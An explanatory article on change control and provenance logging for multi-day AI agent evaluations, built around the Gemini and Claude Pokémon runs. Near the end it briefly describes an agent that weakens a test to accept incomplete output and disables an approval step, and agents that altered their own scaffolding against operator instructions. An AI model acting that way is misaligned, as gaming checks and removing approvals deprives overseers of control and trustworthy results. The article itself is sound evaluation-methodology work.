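# Change control and provenance logging for AI agent evaluations that run for days

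## What a harness is and why it gets changed during long runs

An AI agent is a language model together with software that lets it act. By itself, the model takes in text and produces text. To repair a program or run a shop, it needs this software to supply the relevant files, carry out the commands it writes, keep notes from one call to the next, and end the run when the work is done. Engineers call this software the harness, or sometimes the scaffold. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, for example, are coding harnesses around those companies' models.

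Researchers evaluate agents by giving them tasks and scoring the outcome, and some of these evaluations now run for days or weeks. *EdgeBench* (2026) had agents work over day-long stretches on 134 tasks, for a total of roughly 38,000 hours. The harness often changes during runs this long because someone fixes a bug in it, the vendor ships an update, or the agent writes itself a new tool. It is then hard to tell what the final score shows about the model, which is usually what people wanted to learn. Change control helps by settling in advance who may alter the harness and under what rules. Provenance logging helps by recording which version was in use at each moment, who changed it, and why.

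### One step of the agent loop

Every agent of this kind runs in a loop. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the one inside OpenAI's Codex. A single step goes like this:

1. The harness builds the context, meaning all the text that the model will receive. In Codex this includes general instructions, a list of tools, a description of what the agent may touch, the current folder, the user's request and everything that has happened so far.
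2. The harness sends the context to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a tool call, for example a request to list the files in a folder.
3. If the model returned a tool call, the harness runs it.
4. The harness adds the result to the context and goes back to the start.

The loop ends when the model produces a message with no tool call in it.

In an example from Anthropic's developer documentation, a user asks Claude to fix the failing tests in one file. In the first turn, the model requests a test run, and the harness runs the tests and returns three failures. In the second, the model requests the contents of two files. In the third, it edits one of them and reruns the tests, which pass. The fourth turn is a message telling the user so. The model selected each action, and the harness carried it out and returned the result. The harness can also limit the number of turns.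 With a limit of two, this session would have ended before the edit, and the same model would have failed the task.

*MedicalHarness* (2026), a comparison of models and harnesses on medical tasks, expresses the same division in symbols, with $s_t$ for the state at step $t$, $m$ for the model, $h$ for the harness and $x$ for the task. The harness first turns the state into a context, $c_t = C_h(s_t)$. Given that context, the model samples an action $a_t$ from its response distribution $\pi_m$. The harness then carries out the action using a second procedure, $U_h$, which takes the state, the action and the task and returns an observation $o_t$ and a new state $s_{t+1}$. A third procedure, $T_h$, determines when the episode ends. The model appears only in $\pi_m$, and its only input is $c_t$.

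This matters more as a run gets longer, because a model can take in only so much text at once. Codex uses compaction, which replaces a long conversation with a shorter stand-in. Claude Code summarizes older messages, and Anthropic warns that specific instructions from early in a conversation may be lost in the summary. The AI Village is a long-running public experiment in which agents from several companies work side by side. According to Asterisk's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, each agent there takes one action at a time, and after 40 actions it has to decide what to add to a memory file. The next session starts from that file. So after a few days, most of the information a model has about its own earlier work has passed through the harness's memory rules.

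### The agent's harness and the evaluation harness

"Harness" can also mean the software that evaluates an agent, which causes a lot of confusion. De Macedo (2026), in *What makes a harness a harness*, traces the word to software testing, where a test harness is the set of scripts that runs a piece of code under controlled conditions. Machine learning researchers then used it for the software that runs a model through a set of tasks and grades it. The word was applied to the agent's own harness last. In De Macedo's distinction, the agent's harness works during the task, while the evaluation harness observes from outside and afterwards.

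In Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, the evaluation harness supplies the instructions and tools and records the agent's steps, as well as grading the result. The same software can serve as both the agent's harness and the evaluation harness, so an evaluator needs to know which role a given change affected. A change to the agent's harness alters what the agent can do, while a change to the evaluation harness alters the task or the grade. If the agent can run the same test suite that later decides its score, editing that suite mid-run alters both what the agent can do and how it is graded.

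### Eight parts that can change

"The harness changed" is too vague for a log entry. Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026), in *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness*, split the harness into eight components and illustrate them with an agent that does research in a web browser. The last column below adds an invented example of how each component could change halfway through a similar agent's run.

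| Component | What it controls | A possible mid-run change |
|---|---|---|
| Orchestration and planning | How the agent divides the task, in what order it acts, when it stops | The agent must now do a second round of searches before it may stop |
| Context and memory | What the model sees, and what lasts from one session to the next | The harness keeps the last 20 web pages in view instead of the last 50 |
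| Tool and action interfaces | Which actions exist, and how the model's text becomes an action | The operator adds a tool that extracts text from PDFs |
| Operational knowledge | Standing instructions and procedures | A new line tells the agent to prefer primary sources |
| Sandboxing | Hard limits on files, network and processes | The operator opens three more web domains to the agent |
| Permission model | Which actions are automatic, need approval or are off limits | Signing in to a website no longer needs a person's approval |
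| Verification, evaluation and observability | Checks on the output, and records of behavior | The harness starts rejecting reports whose citations do not support their claims |
| Execution runtime and lifecycle management | Checkpoints, retries, time limits | A failed page request gets five retries instead of one |

Gertler and colleagues distinguish sandboxing from permissions because either can fail while the other holds. An agent inside an intact sandbox can still delete files it was not authorized to delete, and no approval rule can contain a process that has already escaped the sandbox.

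*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) divides the harness into six parts, with no separate place for permissions and sandboxing. The finer list seems more useful for logging, since a wider permission and a looser sandbox carry different risks. But that list rests mostly on evidence from coding agents, and Gertler and colleagues treat its fit to other kinds of work as a hypothesis.

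A material change is one that could alter what the agent can do or how its work is judged. Gertler and colleagues define it more mechanically, as any change that alters the configuration of any of the eight components, the model that the harness runs with, or the ability to keep and reverse changes. Their definition is easier to apply during a run because nobody has to guess whether a change will have an effect before recording it.

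### Why long runs get changed

When each task in a benchmark takes ten minutes, a researcher who finds a fault in the harness can fix it, throw the results away and start again. Few people would do the same on day ten of a two-week run. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes setting 16 copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to write a compiler, which took two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions and cost just under 20,000 dollars. Much smaller sums also affect what researchers do. *ReLiveGym* (2026), which replays weeks of events to an agent, left out stronger models where a cheaper model from the same family already cost 20 dollars in a single run.

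*Harness or Model?* (2026) was carefully planned to isolate the effect of the harness on coding results, but its protocol still needed seven amendments. One raised a spending cap from $4 to $8 after a rehearsal hit the limit. Another gave some agents machines with more memory because their processes had been crashing. The researchers logged every amendment and made each one before collecting the data it affected. That is much cleaner than changing a run in progress, though the same kinds of problems prompt both.

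Some faults also show up only after a long time. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a bug that shipped on March 26, 2026. The harness was supposed to clear the model's older reasoning once, when a user came back to a session after more than an hour away. Instead, it cleared the reasoning on every turn for the rest of the session, so the model kept working with less and less record of why it had done things. The bug got past code reviews and automated tests, and Anthropic needed over a week to find the cause. A ten-minute benchmark task never sits idle for an hour, so it would not have triggered the bug.

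Operators also change the harness when they see the agent failing. Carlini's agents did well while they had hundreds of separate tests to work through, but they got stuck on the Linux kernel. Compiling it is one huge task, so every agent hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' work. Carlini built a new test setup that compiled most of the kernel with GCC, an established compiler, and only the remaining files with the agents' own compiler, so that each agent could work on a different bug. Near the end, when new features kept breaking old ones, he added automatic checks to prevent that. Both were mainly changes to verification, in the terms of the table above.

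The finished compiler can build a working Linux kernel. Carlini designed the project as a capability benchmark, and it is strong evidence of what Opus 4.6 can do while an expert adjusts its setup. The account doesn't include a run that kept the first day's setup throughout, so we can't tell whether the model would have succeeded without those adjustments.

In Project Vend, Anthropic had a Claude agent run a small vending business, and the developers later expanded its harness. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* lists what they added: a customer database, inventory lists with purchase prices, a web browser, a second agent for merchandise, and a rule that the agent had to research and calculate its prices instead of guessing them. The business did much better afterwards. Anthropic calls this "phase two", but concedes that the line between the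 phases is not completely clean.

Vendors also change harnesses on their own schedule. Anthropic's (2026) release notes for Claude Code list seven releases dated between October 30 and November 10. The November 6 release changed when a self-paced loop ends. The November 9 release changed notifications about background commands so that they show the model only the start and end of any command longer than 1,000 characters. It also changed the model for some users by moving their saved choice from Claude Fable 5.1 to the newer Fable. By default, a standard installation downloads updates in the background and applies them the next time the program starts. An evaluator who doesn't turn this off may get a new version after any crash, or many times over if the harness starts a fresh session for each piece of work, as Carlini's did. A silent change is a material change that the evaluators neither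 made nor heard about.

Tools from outside suppliers can also change the harness during a run. Many agents reach them through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting tools, and Bolin points out that a server using this protocol can change its list of tools in the middle of a conversation.

Finally, agents change their own working conditions. AI Digest's *Improve your memory!* (2026) describes a day in May 2026 when the operators of the AI Village told the agents to improve their memory, but also told them they could not change their scaffolding. The agents built external memory stores anyway, and one wrote a script to stop itself from sending duplicate messages. By evening, the agents were working with different memory and different checks, although none of the operators' settings had changed.

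A harness does not have to change during a long run. For its two browser tasks, *ReLiveGym* used an existing harness pinned to a specific version number. Someone has to decide to pin the version before the run starts.

### What the score belongs to

Some vocabulary makes the problem easier to state. A run is one continuous attempt at a task, from the starting state to the end. The effective configuration is the set of prompts, tools, memory rules, limits and model version actually in force at a given moment, which may differ from what the settings file lists. A segment is a stretch of the run during which the effective configuration did not change. Here is an invented run of ten days with two changes:

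| Day | Event | Segment that begins | Effective configuration from then on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The run starts | 1 | Model M, harness version 1.0, no web browser |
| 4 | The operator sees the agent going in circles and adds a web browser | 2 | Model M, version 1.0, web browser |
| 7 | The program crashes and restarts with a vendor update that shortens long command outputs | 3 | Model M, version 1.1, web browser, shortened outputs |
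| 10 | The run ends and the evaluation harness scores the result | none | none |

An operator who wrote down only their own changes would report two segments here, not three.

If nothing had changed, the score would belong to model M and one harness together. Anthropic likewise says that an evaluation of "an agent" measures the harness and the model working together. Scores therefore need to be compared with care, because a difference may come from the model, the harness or the interaction between them, as *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) stresses. The harness can have a large effect. Gertler and colleagues cite a coding benchmark on which one model scored 2% in one harness and 12% in another.

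After the two changes, the score measures model M with a sequence of three harnesses, $h_1$, $h_2$ and $h_3$. Scoring each segment separately does not solve this, because the segments are not independent trials. When the third harness comes into use on day 7, the agent continues from files, notes and half-finished work it produced under the other two. In the notation above, the state $s_t$ carries over when $h$ changes.

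If model M runs under $h_1$, then $h_2$, then $h_3$ and receives a single score, what that score shows about M depends partly on who is asking. A company that plans to use the final harness wants to know how M would do with $h_3$ from a fresh start. A researcher comparing models wants to know whether a different model, given the same browser on day 4, would have done as well.

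## A worked case: the Pokémon runs of Gemini and Claude

The best documented example of a harness changing during a long run comes from language models playing *Pokémon Blue*. In the game, the player walks through towns, caves and mazes, trains a team of creatures, wins badges from eight gym leaders and then beats a champion. One playthrough can take a model weeks. Several developers have streamed their models' playthroughs live, so outsiders saw many of the harness changes as they happened.

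Joel Zhang, a software engineer with no connection to Google, began streaming Gemini 2.5 Pro playing Pokémon on March 28, 2025. Gemini finished the game on May 2 after 813 hours, during which Zhang kept changing the harness. On May 22 he started a second run, which took 406.5 hours, and this time he held the harness fixed. *Gemini 2.5*, Google's technical report on the model (Gemini Team, 2025), later gave the main figures. The two runs can't show that a finished harness makes the model twice as fast.

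### What Zhang changed during the first run

On every turn, Zhang's harness took a screenshot, drew a grid over it, and added facts from the game's memory, such as the player's position and the state of the team. It also kept a text map of every tile the player had explored, labeled by type. About every 100 turns it replaced the old messages with a summary, and every 25 turns another instance of Gemini criticized the play. Zhang removed the images for one stretch of the game, and the model did about as well without them. Apparently, the model relied mostly on text that the harness had prepared.

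Three sources describe the known changes: the Gemini Team's report; Zhang's own page, *Gemini Plays Pokemon* (2025); and Bradshaw's *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?* (2025), an essay written during the first run.

| When | Change | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| April 14 | Zhang adds a pathfinder, a separate instance of Gemini that plans routes | A maze in the Rocket Hideout, which Gemini then solves |
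| By the third week of April | He edits the prompt to discourage planning routes across several floors | Gemini was hallucinating when it planned them |
| By the third week of April | He tells Gemini to speak to one character twice to get the Lift Key | A bug in the original game |
| Near the end of the run | He adds a second helper for puzzles that involve pushing boulders | Gemini had solved two of the four in Victory Road, but was slow on the others |

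Only one of these changes has an exact date, and the list is probably incomplete. The accounts also disagree in places. Zhang wrote that the Lift Key was the only exception to his rule against specific hints. But Bradshaw describes him instructing Gemini to stay on one floor of the Rocket Hideout and solve the maze there. (Gemini left the floor anyway.)

It is also unclear what the pathfinder's prompt contained. According to a notice on the stream in April, the pathfinder simulated breadth-first search, a standard method for finding the shortest route. By June, Zhang's page described the pathfinder as free to use any method, and the Gemini Team also wrote that the prompt did not specify an algorithm. Zhang may have changed the prompt in between, or the April notice may have been loosely worded. Dated copies of the prompt would have shown whether it changed.

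### Why the harness can't take credit for the halving

The Gemini Team calls Zhang's first attempt the development run. During a development run, people are still changing the harness in response to what the agent does. A confirmatory run starts from the beginning with the harness frozen. Zhang's second run comes close to a confirmatory run because he promised not to intervene unless a limitation of the system left Gemini stuck, in which case he would fix the problem and start over.

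It's slightly unclear which harness Zhang froze. He launched a second run on May 17, then restarted it on May 22 so that it would begin together with a new Claude stream. He writes on his page that the restarted run had "minor harness improvements", but a paragraph later he says that prompts and tooling had not changed. Perhaps he made the improvements before May 22 and changed nothing afterward.

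The model also changed between runs, from Gemini 2.5 Pro 03-25 to 05-06, which is a bigger problem for comparing them. For the second run, Zhang also added an instruction to play as a complete newcomer and disregard what the model remembered about the game. Gemini had previously spent many hours looking for Tea, an item that exists only in a later remake. The Gemini Team thinks the instruction helped prevent such mistakes but may have hurt in a few places where accurate memories would have been useful.

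The runs also differed in what the agent did. Gemini started both with the same creature, but only the second run included the Seafoam Islands, an optional dungeon that the Gemini Team considers probably the hardest in the game. The second run was faster despite this extra dungeon.

As a simplification, suppose the effects multiply. The speedup is then

$$\frac{813}{406.5} = 2.0 = f_{\text{model}} \times f_{\text{harness}} \times f_{\text{chance}}$$

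where each $f$ is the factor by which that difference alone sped up the game, and the newcomer instruction counts as part of the harness. That is one equation with three unknowns. Suppose chance made no difference and the newer model was 1.5 times as fast as the old one. The harness then contributed a factor of 1.33. If the newer model was actually a little slower, with a factor of 0.9, the harness contributed 2.2. Both stories fit the two results equally well.

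Running the older model with the final harness from the start would have helped to separate the effects of the model and the harness. Running the newer model with the changing harness would be hard even in principle, because Zhang added each part where the older model got stuck, and a different model would have got stuck in different places.

Chance could easily affect the results in a game like this. In the Safari Zone, the player has 500 steps per visit to find two required items, and Gemini needed 17 attempts in the first run and 5 in the second. At least one of the early failures happened because the player's bag had no room for the item. Bradshaw estimated that a rigorous comparison would take at least ten full playthroughs, and perhaps a year. Ten runs of 813 hours, one after another, would take 339 days, which is close to his estimate, and running them in parallel would shorten that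 time without reducing the cost.

Google's report includes a comparison with the harness held fixed. Gemini 2.5 Pro progressed much faster than Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller model, with the same starting Pokémon. This is good evidence that the model matters inside Zhang's harness. But Pro and Flash differ much more than two releases of Pro do, so we can't infer from this comparison how much of the halving came from the update.

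### Hours, actions and the missing 48 hours

Even the size of the improvement depends on the unit used to measure it. Gemini took roughly 106,500 actions in the first run and 36,801 in the second, counting each sequence of button presses it sent to the game as one action.

| | First run | Second run | First divided by second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours | 813 | 406.5 | 2.0 |
| Actions | about 106,500 | 36,801 | 2.9 |
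| Seconds per action | 27.5 | 39.8 | 0.69 |

Gemini finished with about a third as many actions, but each took 45% longer. The newer model may have reasoned for longer before acting, consulted the helpers more often because it had them from the beginning, or sent longer sequences of button presses. Google's servers may also have been slower in May and June. These explanations have different implications for how well the model played, and the totals aren't enough to tell which of them apply.

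The first run's action count is also too low. Bradshaw noticed that a chart of Gemini's progress ran to about 485 hours when the stream's timer had reached only 440. Zhang explained that the timer and the step counter had been off for the first 48 hours or so. He corrected the timer but couldn't correct the action count because nobody knew how many actions were missing.

We can make a rough estimate by assuming that the final figure still has this gap. The recorded actions then cover about 765 hours of play, not 813, at an average of 25.9 seconds each. At that pace, the first 48 hours would add about 6,700 actions, bringing the total to about 113,000 and the improvement to a factor of 3.1. The estimate is off if Gemini acted faster or slower in its first two days than later. A log with a timestamp for each action would have made this guess unnecessary. The error was found only because an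 outsider compared a chart with a video stream.

Whether to measure a run in hours or actions depends on the purpose. Hours include delays unrelated to the agent's play, such as a busy server or a cap on user requests. Actions leave out how long the model thought and how much it did each time. The Gemini Team used hours for its main charts because models differ in how long they take per action. Flash, for example, acts much faster than Pro but needs more actions to reach the same point, so it compares better with Pro in hours than in actions. The team also plotted actions and advised readers to consider them alongside time or cost.

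### How people used the result

Comparisons with Claude began before Gemini's first run was over. Anthropic had promoted Pokémon as a test when it released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and its stream, ClaudePlaysPokemon, was running at the same time. By April, Gemini had got nearly twice as far in the game with about 68,000 actions, while Claude had taken 215,000. Logan Kilpatrick, who led product for Google's AI Studio, posted that the next best model had only three badges and that it used a different harness.

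After Gemini won, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, celebrated publicly. Sportskeeda called the result a significant win over Claude, while noting that the two models work differently. A few weeks later, PC Gamer drew the opposite conclusion from the same 800 hours in *Google AI happens to be really bad at playing Pokémon*. That headline treated the 800 hours as a measure of Gemini's ability, although Gemini spent some of them on mazes and puzzles before Zhang had built the helpers for them.

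Bradshaw thought nobody knew which model was better. Both harnesses included notes, a critic, data from the game's memory and some help with navigation, but these worked differently. Gemini received more detailed text labels and a text map, a real advantage for models that could barely read the screen. Claude had a tool that walked the character to any reachable square in view, which Bradshaw thought was arguably the better navigation tool. A commenter disagreed strongly, because Gemini's pathfinder could plan a route halfway across a map. If two people who watched both streams can't agree on which tool helped more, evaluators probably can't adjust the scores for the difference.

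Bradshaw also considered the test tainted because the harness kept changing. A friend of his had tried models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in a basic harness and found that all struggled to leave the bedroom where the game begins. The differences between the models were subtle by comparison.

Zhang largely agreed. On his page, he asked visitors not to treat the stream as a benchmark because the models had different tools and received different information. When someone on Reddit asked why Gemini had done so much better than Claude, he answered, "Better framework, in my opinion."

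One commenter replied that Bradshaw was attacking a straw man. The commenter said that nobody had called the stream a rigorous test, that it was obviously for fun, and that getting so far with a fairly light harness was still an achievement. This is fair to Zhang, and to Kilpatrick, whose post did mention the harness. But the caveat got lost as other people repeated the result. Google later used the runs in its technical report as evidence of long-term planning and coherence. The Gemini Team clearly labeled the development run and described the final harness in some detail, but it didn't publish a dated list of what had changed.

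### Changing the harness between models

David Hershey of Anthropic runs ClaudePlaysPokemon, in which Claude plays the nearly identical *Pokémon Red*. Hershey changes his harness too, but mostly when a new model comes out and the game starts over. He keeps a public, though incomplete, list of changes from one model to the next, so readers can consider what effect each change might have had.

*Insights into Claude Opus 4.5 from Pokémon* (2025) summarizes the changes for that model. Hershey added support for Surf, a move for crossing water that no earlier Claude had got far enough to need. He also removed several tailored prompts, which if anything made the game harder. The remaining changes dealt with spinners, floor tiles that send the character sliding across a room. The navigation tool began treating them as obstacles, and the harness waited for the character to stop moving before taking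 the next screenshot.

Earlier Claude models had been stuck for months in the Rocket Hideout, a maze full of spinners, and at Erika's gym. Opus 4.5 got past both. The harness changes that made the Hideout easier were introduced at the same time as the new model, so either could have contributed to the progress there. *Insights into Claude Opus 4.5 from Pokémon* concludes that the changes made the maze easier but not trivial, and Opus 4.5 still took about 9,000 steps on a single spinner problem. Erika's gym is better evidence that the model itself improved, because the obstacle there was a tree that the player has to cut down, and none of the listed changes seems to help with that.

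Opus 4.7 finished *Pokémon Red* in May 2026. For this run, Hershey added a tool for zooming in on part of the screen and another for saving screenshots (Hu, 2026, *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased*). He had already removed the critic and some visual hints in earlier versions. The previous model, Opus 4.6, had spent months in Victory Road because it couldn't reliably recognize the switches that the boulders have to land on. Viewers saw Opus 4.7 find the switches without zooming, so the zoom tool probably didn't decide the outcome. More generally, if the log has no calls to an added tool at the critical point, the tool can't have done much there.

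Another change affected the step count. According to viewers, the harness now let Claude press a button several times in one step during conversations and menus, where it had previously been limited to one press. If getting out of a battle takes 12 presses, that is 12 steps under the old rule but only 3 at four presses per step. On a chart of steps, the model would look four times as efficient without playing any better. One viewer suspected that Opus 4.7 needed more button presses than Opus 4.6 to make the same progress.

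The new rule may also have helped the model play better. Each step takes up some of the model's context, so a battle that ends in 3 steps leaves more room for the puzzle around it. Converting the old counts into presses and comparing those would therefore not be enough. But an older model might have used the same freedom to make longer mistakes.

Luck played a part again. Opus 4.7 happened to throw away the item that teaches Dig, a move for escaping from caves. Earlier Claudes had used Dig when they got confused, and each time they lost their progress on the puzzles.

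The obvious remedy is to run all the models through one harness. When Opus 4.5 came out, nobody had done this for full playthroughs because they were too slow and expensive, and the main harness developers each had free access to only one company's models. *Gemini 3 Pro vs 2.5 Pro in Pokemon Crystal* describes how Zhang has since raced two Gemini models through a later game.

### Fable 5 and the vision-only harness

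By 2026 developers were moving toward simpler harnesses. Gemini went on to finish Pokémon games with less and less help, including in a harness roughly comparable to Claude's. In June 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Fable 5 had beaten *Pokémon FireRed*, a remake of the original games, "with a minimal, vision-only harness." According to the caption of the accompanying time-lapse video, the model saw only raw screenshots, with no maps, navigation aids or extra information about the state of the game.

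A harness like this removes much of the difficulty in the earlier comparisons, because it has no pathfinder that someone could improve partway through a run. If Fable 5 did finish the game from screenshots alone, as Anthropic describes, it did not need the text labels and maps that Gemini relied on in 2025.

The launch page gives very little else. Hu looked for more in July 2026 and found no code, no definition of "minimal", and no figures for steps, tokens, cost or the number of attempts. The number of attempts matters because one success in one attempt would be much stronger evidence than one in twenty. The page also has no information on whether the harness changed during the run, or on how the model kept track of a game far too long to fit in its context. The harness must have summarized or stored something.

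Hu built a harness to fit Anthropic's description in about 800 lines of code and published it along with every frame sent to the model. Each turn, the model received one screenshot and its own notes, and could only press buttons or rewrite the notes. Hu had worked out the prompt through earlier failures, then let Fable 5 play a Chinese translation of *FireRed* in a single uninterrupted session. The model won the first badge after 1,785 turns, which cost $65.40. Hu stopped the run at 2,000 turns and estimated that a full game would take tens of thousands of turns and cost a few thousand dollars at most. This makes Anthropic's account more plausible, but the evidence is a single run that won one of the eight badges.

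In Hu's logs, the number of button presses per turn also varied between models using the same harness. The tool's description specified one to five presses at a time. Fable 5 averaged 3.3 per call, and 85% of its calls contained more than one. In Hu's earlier, informal runs with the same harness, Claude Opus 4.8 never sent more than three at once, and a smaller Qwen model sent a single press 60% of the time. Comparing these models by turns would partly measure how many buttons each tends to press before looking at the screen again.

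The logs also showed how much Fable 5 already knew about the game. Hu, like Zhang in his second run, had told the model not to rely on memories of the game, but it wrote the name of a required item, Oak's Parcel, in its notes 141 turns before the game mentioned it. Hu then tried the same model and harness on *Pokémon Crystal*, which Fable 5 seemed to remember in much less detail. The model restarted the game several times and, after 763 turns, had still not got past Route 29, near the beginning.

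## Deciding before the run what may change

Zhang added helpers wherever Gemini got stuck, so nobody could later separate the model's progress from his own. Evaluators can avoid much of this trouble by writing a change plan before the run starts. This short document sets out which parts of the setup may change, who decides, and what happens to the run after a change.

### Writing the plan

One workable order is:

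1. State the question the run should answer, and whether this is a development run or a confirmatory run.
2. Save a copy of the starting configuration.
3. List what may change and what may not, and how the harness will enforce the second list.
4. Choose a default response for each class of change.
5. Set the conditions that trigger a review, and name the person who approves changes.
6. Set aside enough money for at least one restart.

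The two lists in step 3 come from Gertler and colleagues, who would require them in any description of a harness. Enforcement matters most when the agent can edit its own setup. The agent can ignore a prompt that tells it to leave the tests alone, but making the test files read-only blocks the edit. Gertler and colleagues also describe an agent that edits a test to accept incomplete output, then gives a new tool write access, then turns off the approval step for that tool. Someone reviewing these edits one at a time might approve each one, so it's safer to put tests and permissions on the "may not change" list from the start.

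Ideally, the plan covers both development runs, in which people can change almost anything as long as they log it, and a later confirmatory run, which produces the headline score. A confirmatory run on the same task can't show whether the harness works as well on other tasks. Testing that takes a task nobody used during development. Zhang built his boulder helper for the puzzles in Victory Road, and his second run included the same puzzles. That run could show that the finished harness worked without further help, but not that it would work as well on a game he hadn't tuned it for.

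A team can find some faults before the run with little effort. Terminal-Bench's *Continuous Benchmarks*, a post about maintaining a set of command-line tasks for agents, describes several checks. An agent that submits the reference solution should get full marks, one that does nothing should get none, and one instructed to cheat should fail. These checks can reveal, for example, that the scorer rejects correct answers, which the team might otherwise discover on day nine.

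### Four classes of change

After a change, evaluators have four options. They can log the change and continue, treating the run as otherwise intact. They can continue in a new segment, so that the score belongs to a sequence of configurations. They can fork the run from a saved state, usually with one copy under the old configuration and one under the new. Or they can wipe the agent's notes and files and restart.

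| Class of change | Example | Default in a confirmatory run |
|---|---|---|
| Repair that restores documented behavior | The harness deletes the model's older reasoning on every turn instead of once, and the operator fixes it | Continue and log if the fault never affected the agent, otherwise restart |
| New tool or new information | The operator adds a web browser | Restart, or fork to study the tool |
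| Task-specific hint | The operator tells the agent which door leads out of the maze | Refuse, and restart if someone has already given it |
| Change of model, task or scorer | The vendor retires the model | Restart, or regrade if only a hidden scorer changed |

The repair in the table fixes the Claude Code bug described earlier, which appeared only after a session had sat idle for more than an hour. If the agent was never idle that long, it had the documented harness throughout, and the evaluators can just log the fix. If the bug occurred, part of the run used a harness they didn't intend to test. Continuing in a new segment is then reasonable when the damage was brief and the run is nearly over, but the score will include the affected part.

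People will be tempted to call every change a repair, so a good rule is to count a change as a repair only if the operator can point to a sentence, written before the run, that the harness was violating. Zhang's advice about the Lift Key fails this test. He was compensating for a bug in the game, but his harness was working as designed, so the advice was a task-specific hint.

The best way to add a new tool, such as a browser, depends on what the evaluators want to learn. If they want to know how far the agent can get with expert support, they can add the browser, open a new segment and continue. A company that plans to deploy the agent with a browser needs to restart the run, because its agent will have one from the first day. For evaluators who want to know what the browser contributed, it is best to fork the run.

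Hints are harder to undo than tools, because an operator can take away a browser, but the agent may already have copied a hint into its notes. Continuing after a hint makes sense in a development run, where the hint can get the agent past one obstacle so that the developers can see how it handles the next. The part of the task that the hint covered no longer counts as the agent's own work. Helpers like Zhang's boulder solver fall between a tool and a hint. Operators may find it useful to ask whether a change would help on a task they have never seen.

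A change of model normally calls for a restart because the run is meant to measure a particular model. If the old model is no longer available, the evaluators can report the run up to that model's last day, or continue in a new segment and give up on a score for either model alone. A fork is worthwhile if both models are still available and the evaluators want to know how the newer one handles work it has inherited.

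Forking requires more than a copy of the agent's files. The blog post *Hidden Technical Debt of AI Systems* by leehanchung says a saved state should also include the conversation, retrieved memories, tool results, software versions, clocks, databases and unfinished jobs. It also warns against letting the copies share anything they can alter. If two copies of a shop agent use the same database, one can sell stock that the other was relying on. Some parts of a run can't be copied at all, such as the customers of Anthropic's vending agent.

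### What a restart costs

Suppose a run is scheduled to last 240 hours at $50 an hour, and the operators find a serious fault in the harness at hour 144, after spending $7,200.

| Option | Further hours | Further cost | Total cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix it and continue | 96 | $4,800 | $12,000 | One score from two configurations |
| Fork into two parallel copies | 96 | $9,600 | $16,800 | Two endings from the same midpoint |
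| Fix it and restart | 240 | $12,000 | $19,200 | One score from one configuration |

Restarting costs $7,200 more than continuing, which is the amount already spent. If the same fault had occurred at hour 24, the difference would have been only $1,200. A plan could therefore require a restart after any material change in the first day or two, and allow other options later.

A rule of restarting after every fault can become very expensive. If new faults appear at random at an average rate of $\lambda$ per hour, and each one sends the run back to the start, the expected time to complete $L$ uninterrupted hours is

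$$E = \frac{e^{\lambda L} - 1}{\lambda}.$$

With $L = 240$ and an average of one fault per 240 hours, the formula gives about 412 hours and $20,600. With three faults per 240 hours, it gives about 1,527 hours, or 64 days, and $76,000. Faults should become rarer as people fix them, so the formula overestimates the time and cost for a harness that is improving. But it shows why evaluators should look for faults in development runs, where they can fix them and carry on.

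The harness also affects the cost of a restart. Gertler and colleagues cite a comparison that gave one model the same prompt in two setups. Working as a single agent, the model made a broken game in 20 minutes for $9. With a fuller harness that used several agents, it made a working game in 6 hours for $200. Adding the fuller harness partway through development would make every later restart about 22 times as expensive.

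### Zhang's rule for the second run

For his second run, Zhang promised to step in only if a system limitation left Gemini stuck, and then to start over. That promise amounts to a short change plan. On *Gemini Plays Pokemon*, he warned that it might take weeks before he considered the model truly stuck. He also removed a feature, present at the end of the first run, that had let viewers interact with Gemini, so outside information had one less way to reach the model.

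This is a good policy for one person running a stream for fun. The long wait gives the model time to solve a problem alone, and the reset ensures that any completed game comes from a single harness. But the policy has some gaps for a formal evaluation. It gives the wait as "weeks" rather than an exact number, and Zhang would also have had to judge whether the model or his harness was to blame. The page also still described the interval between memory summaries as "subject to change as the experiment progresses". That wording was probably left over from the first run, but it contradicts a freeze.

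The policy also sets no limit on resets. Suppose an agent has a 30% chance of finishing a task, and the evaluators reset it after each failure, up to a total of three attempts. Even if their fixes do nothing, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is $1 - 0.7^3$, or about 66%. A report that mentioned only the last attempt would make the agent look more than twice as reliable as it is. So the plan should require evaluators to count every abandoned attempt, whatever the reason.

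The completed rule might read: "If the agent has earned no badge and entered no new area for 72 hours, someone outside the team reviews the log. If the harness blocked a legal move, we fix it, reset the game and count the attempt as abandoned. Otherwise the agent continues, and at 1,000 hours we record the game as unfinished."

### Triggers, approval and batches

The 72-hour mark in that rule is a trigger, a condition chosen in advance that makes someone review the run. Other triggers could be three crashes of the same kind in a day, or spending 20% above the forecast. The evaluation harness should measure progress, since an agent's notes may describe progress it hasn't made.

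Evaluators need some evidence to set the threshold for reviewing a stalled run. Claude Opus 4.5 spent about 9,000 steps on one spinner problem in Pokémon before getting past it, so a trigger at 5,000 steps could have brought help it didn't need. Evaluators can find the longest stall that an agent recovered from in their development runs and set the trigger somewhat beyond that. If the longest stall was 30 hours, 48 hours might be sensible. Waiting 48 hours costs $2,400 at $50 an hour, so a tight budget may force an earlier review.

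Triggers should also catch suspiciously good progress. Operators naturally investigate when an agent gets stuck, but they may not notice a bug that lets it skip half the task. If they repair only the faults that hurt the agent, the remaining ones will inflate the score.

A colleague who has not spent the week watching the agent fail should approve changes. They can decide from a description of the fault and the proposed fix, without knowing whether the score is ahead of a competitor's. Small teams may not have anyone available overnight, so the plan can authorize a few narrow repairs in advance, such as restarting a crashed program in exactly the same version. Any other change should wait for approval, and if waiting would damage data or let the agent cause harm, the operator should pause the run.

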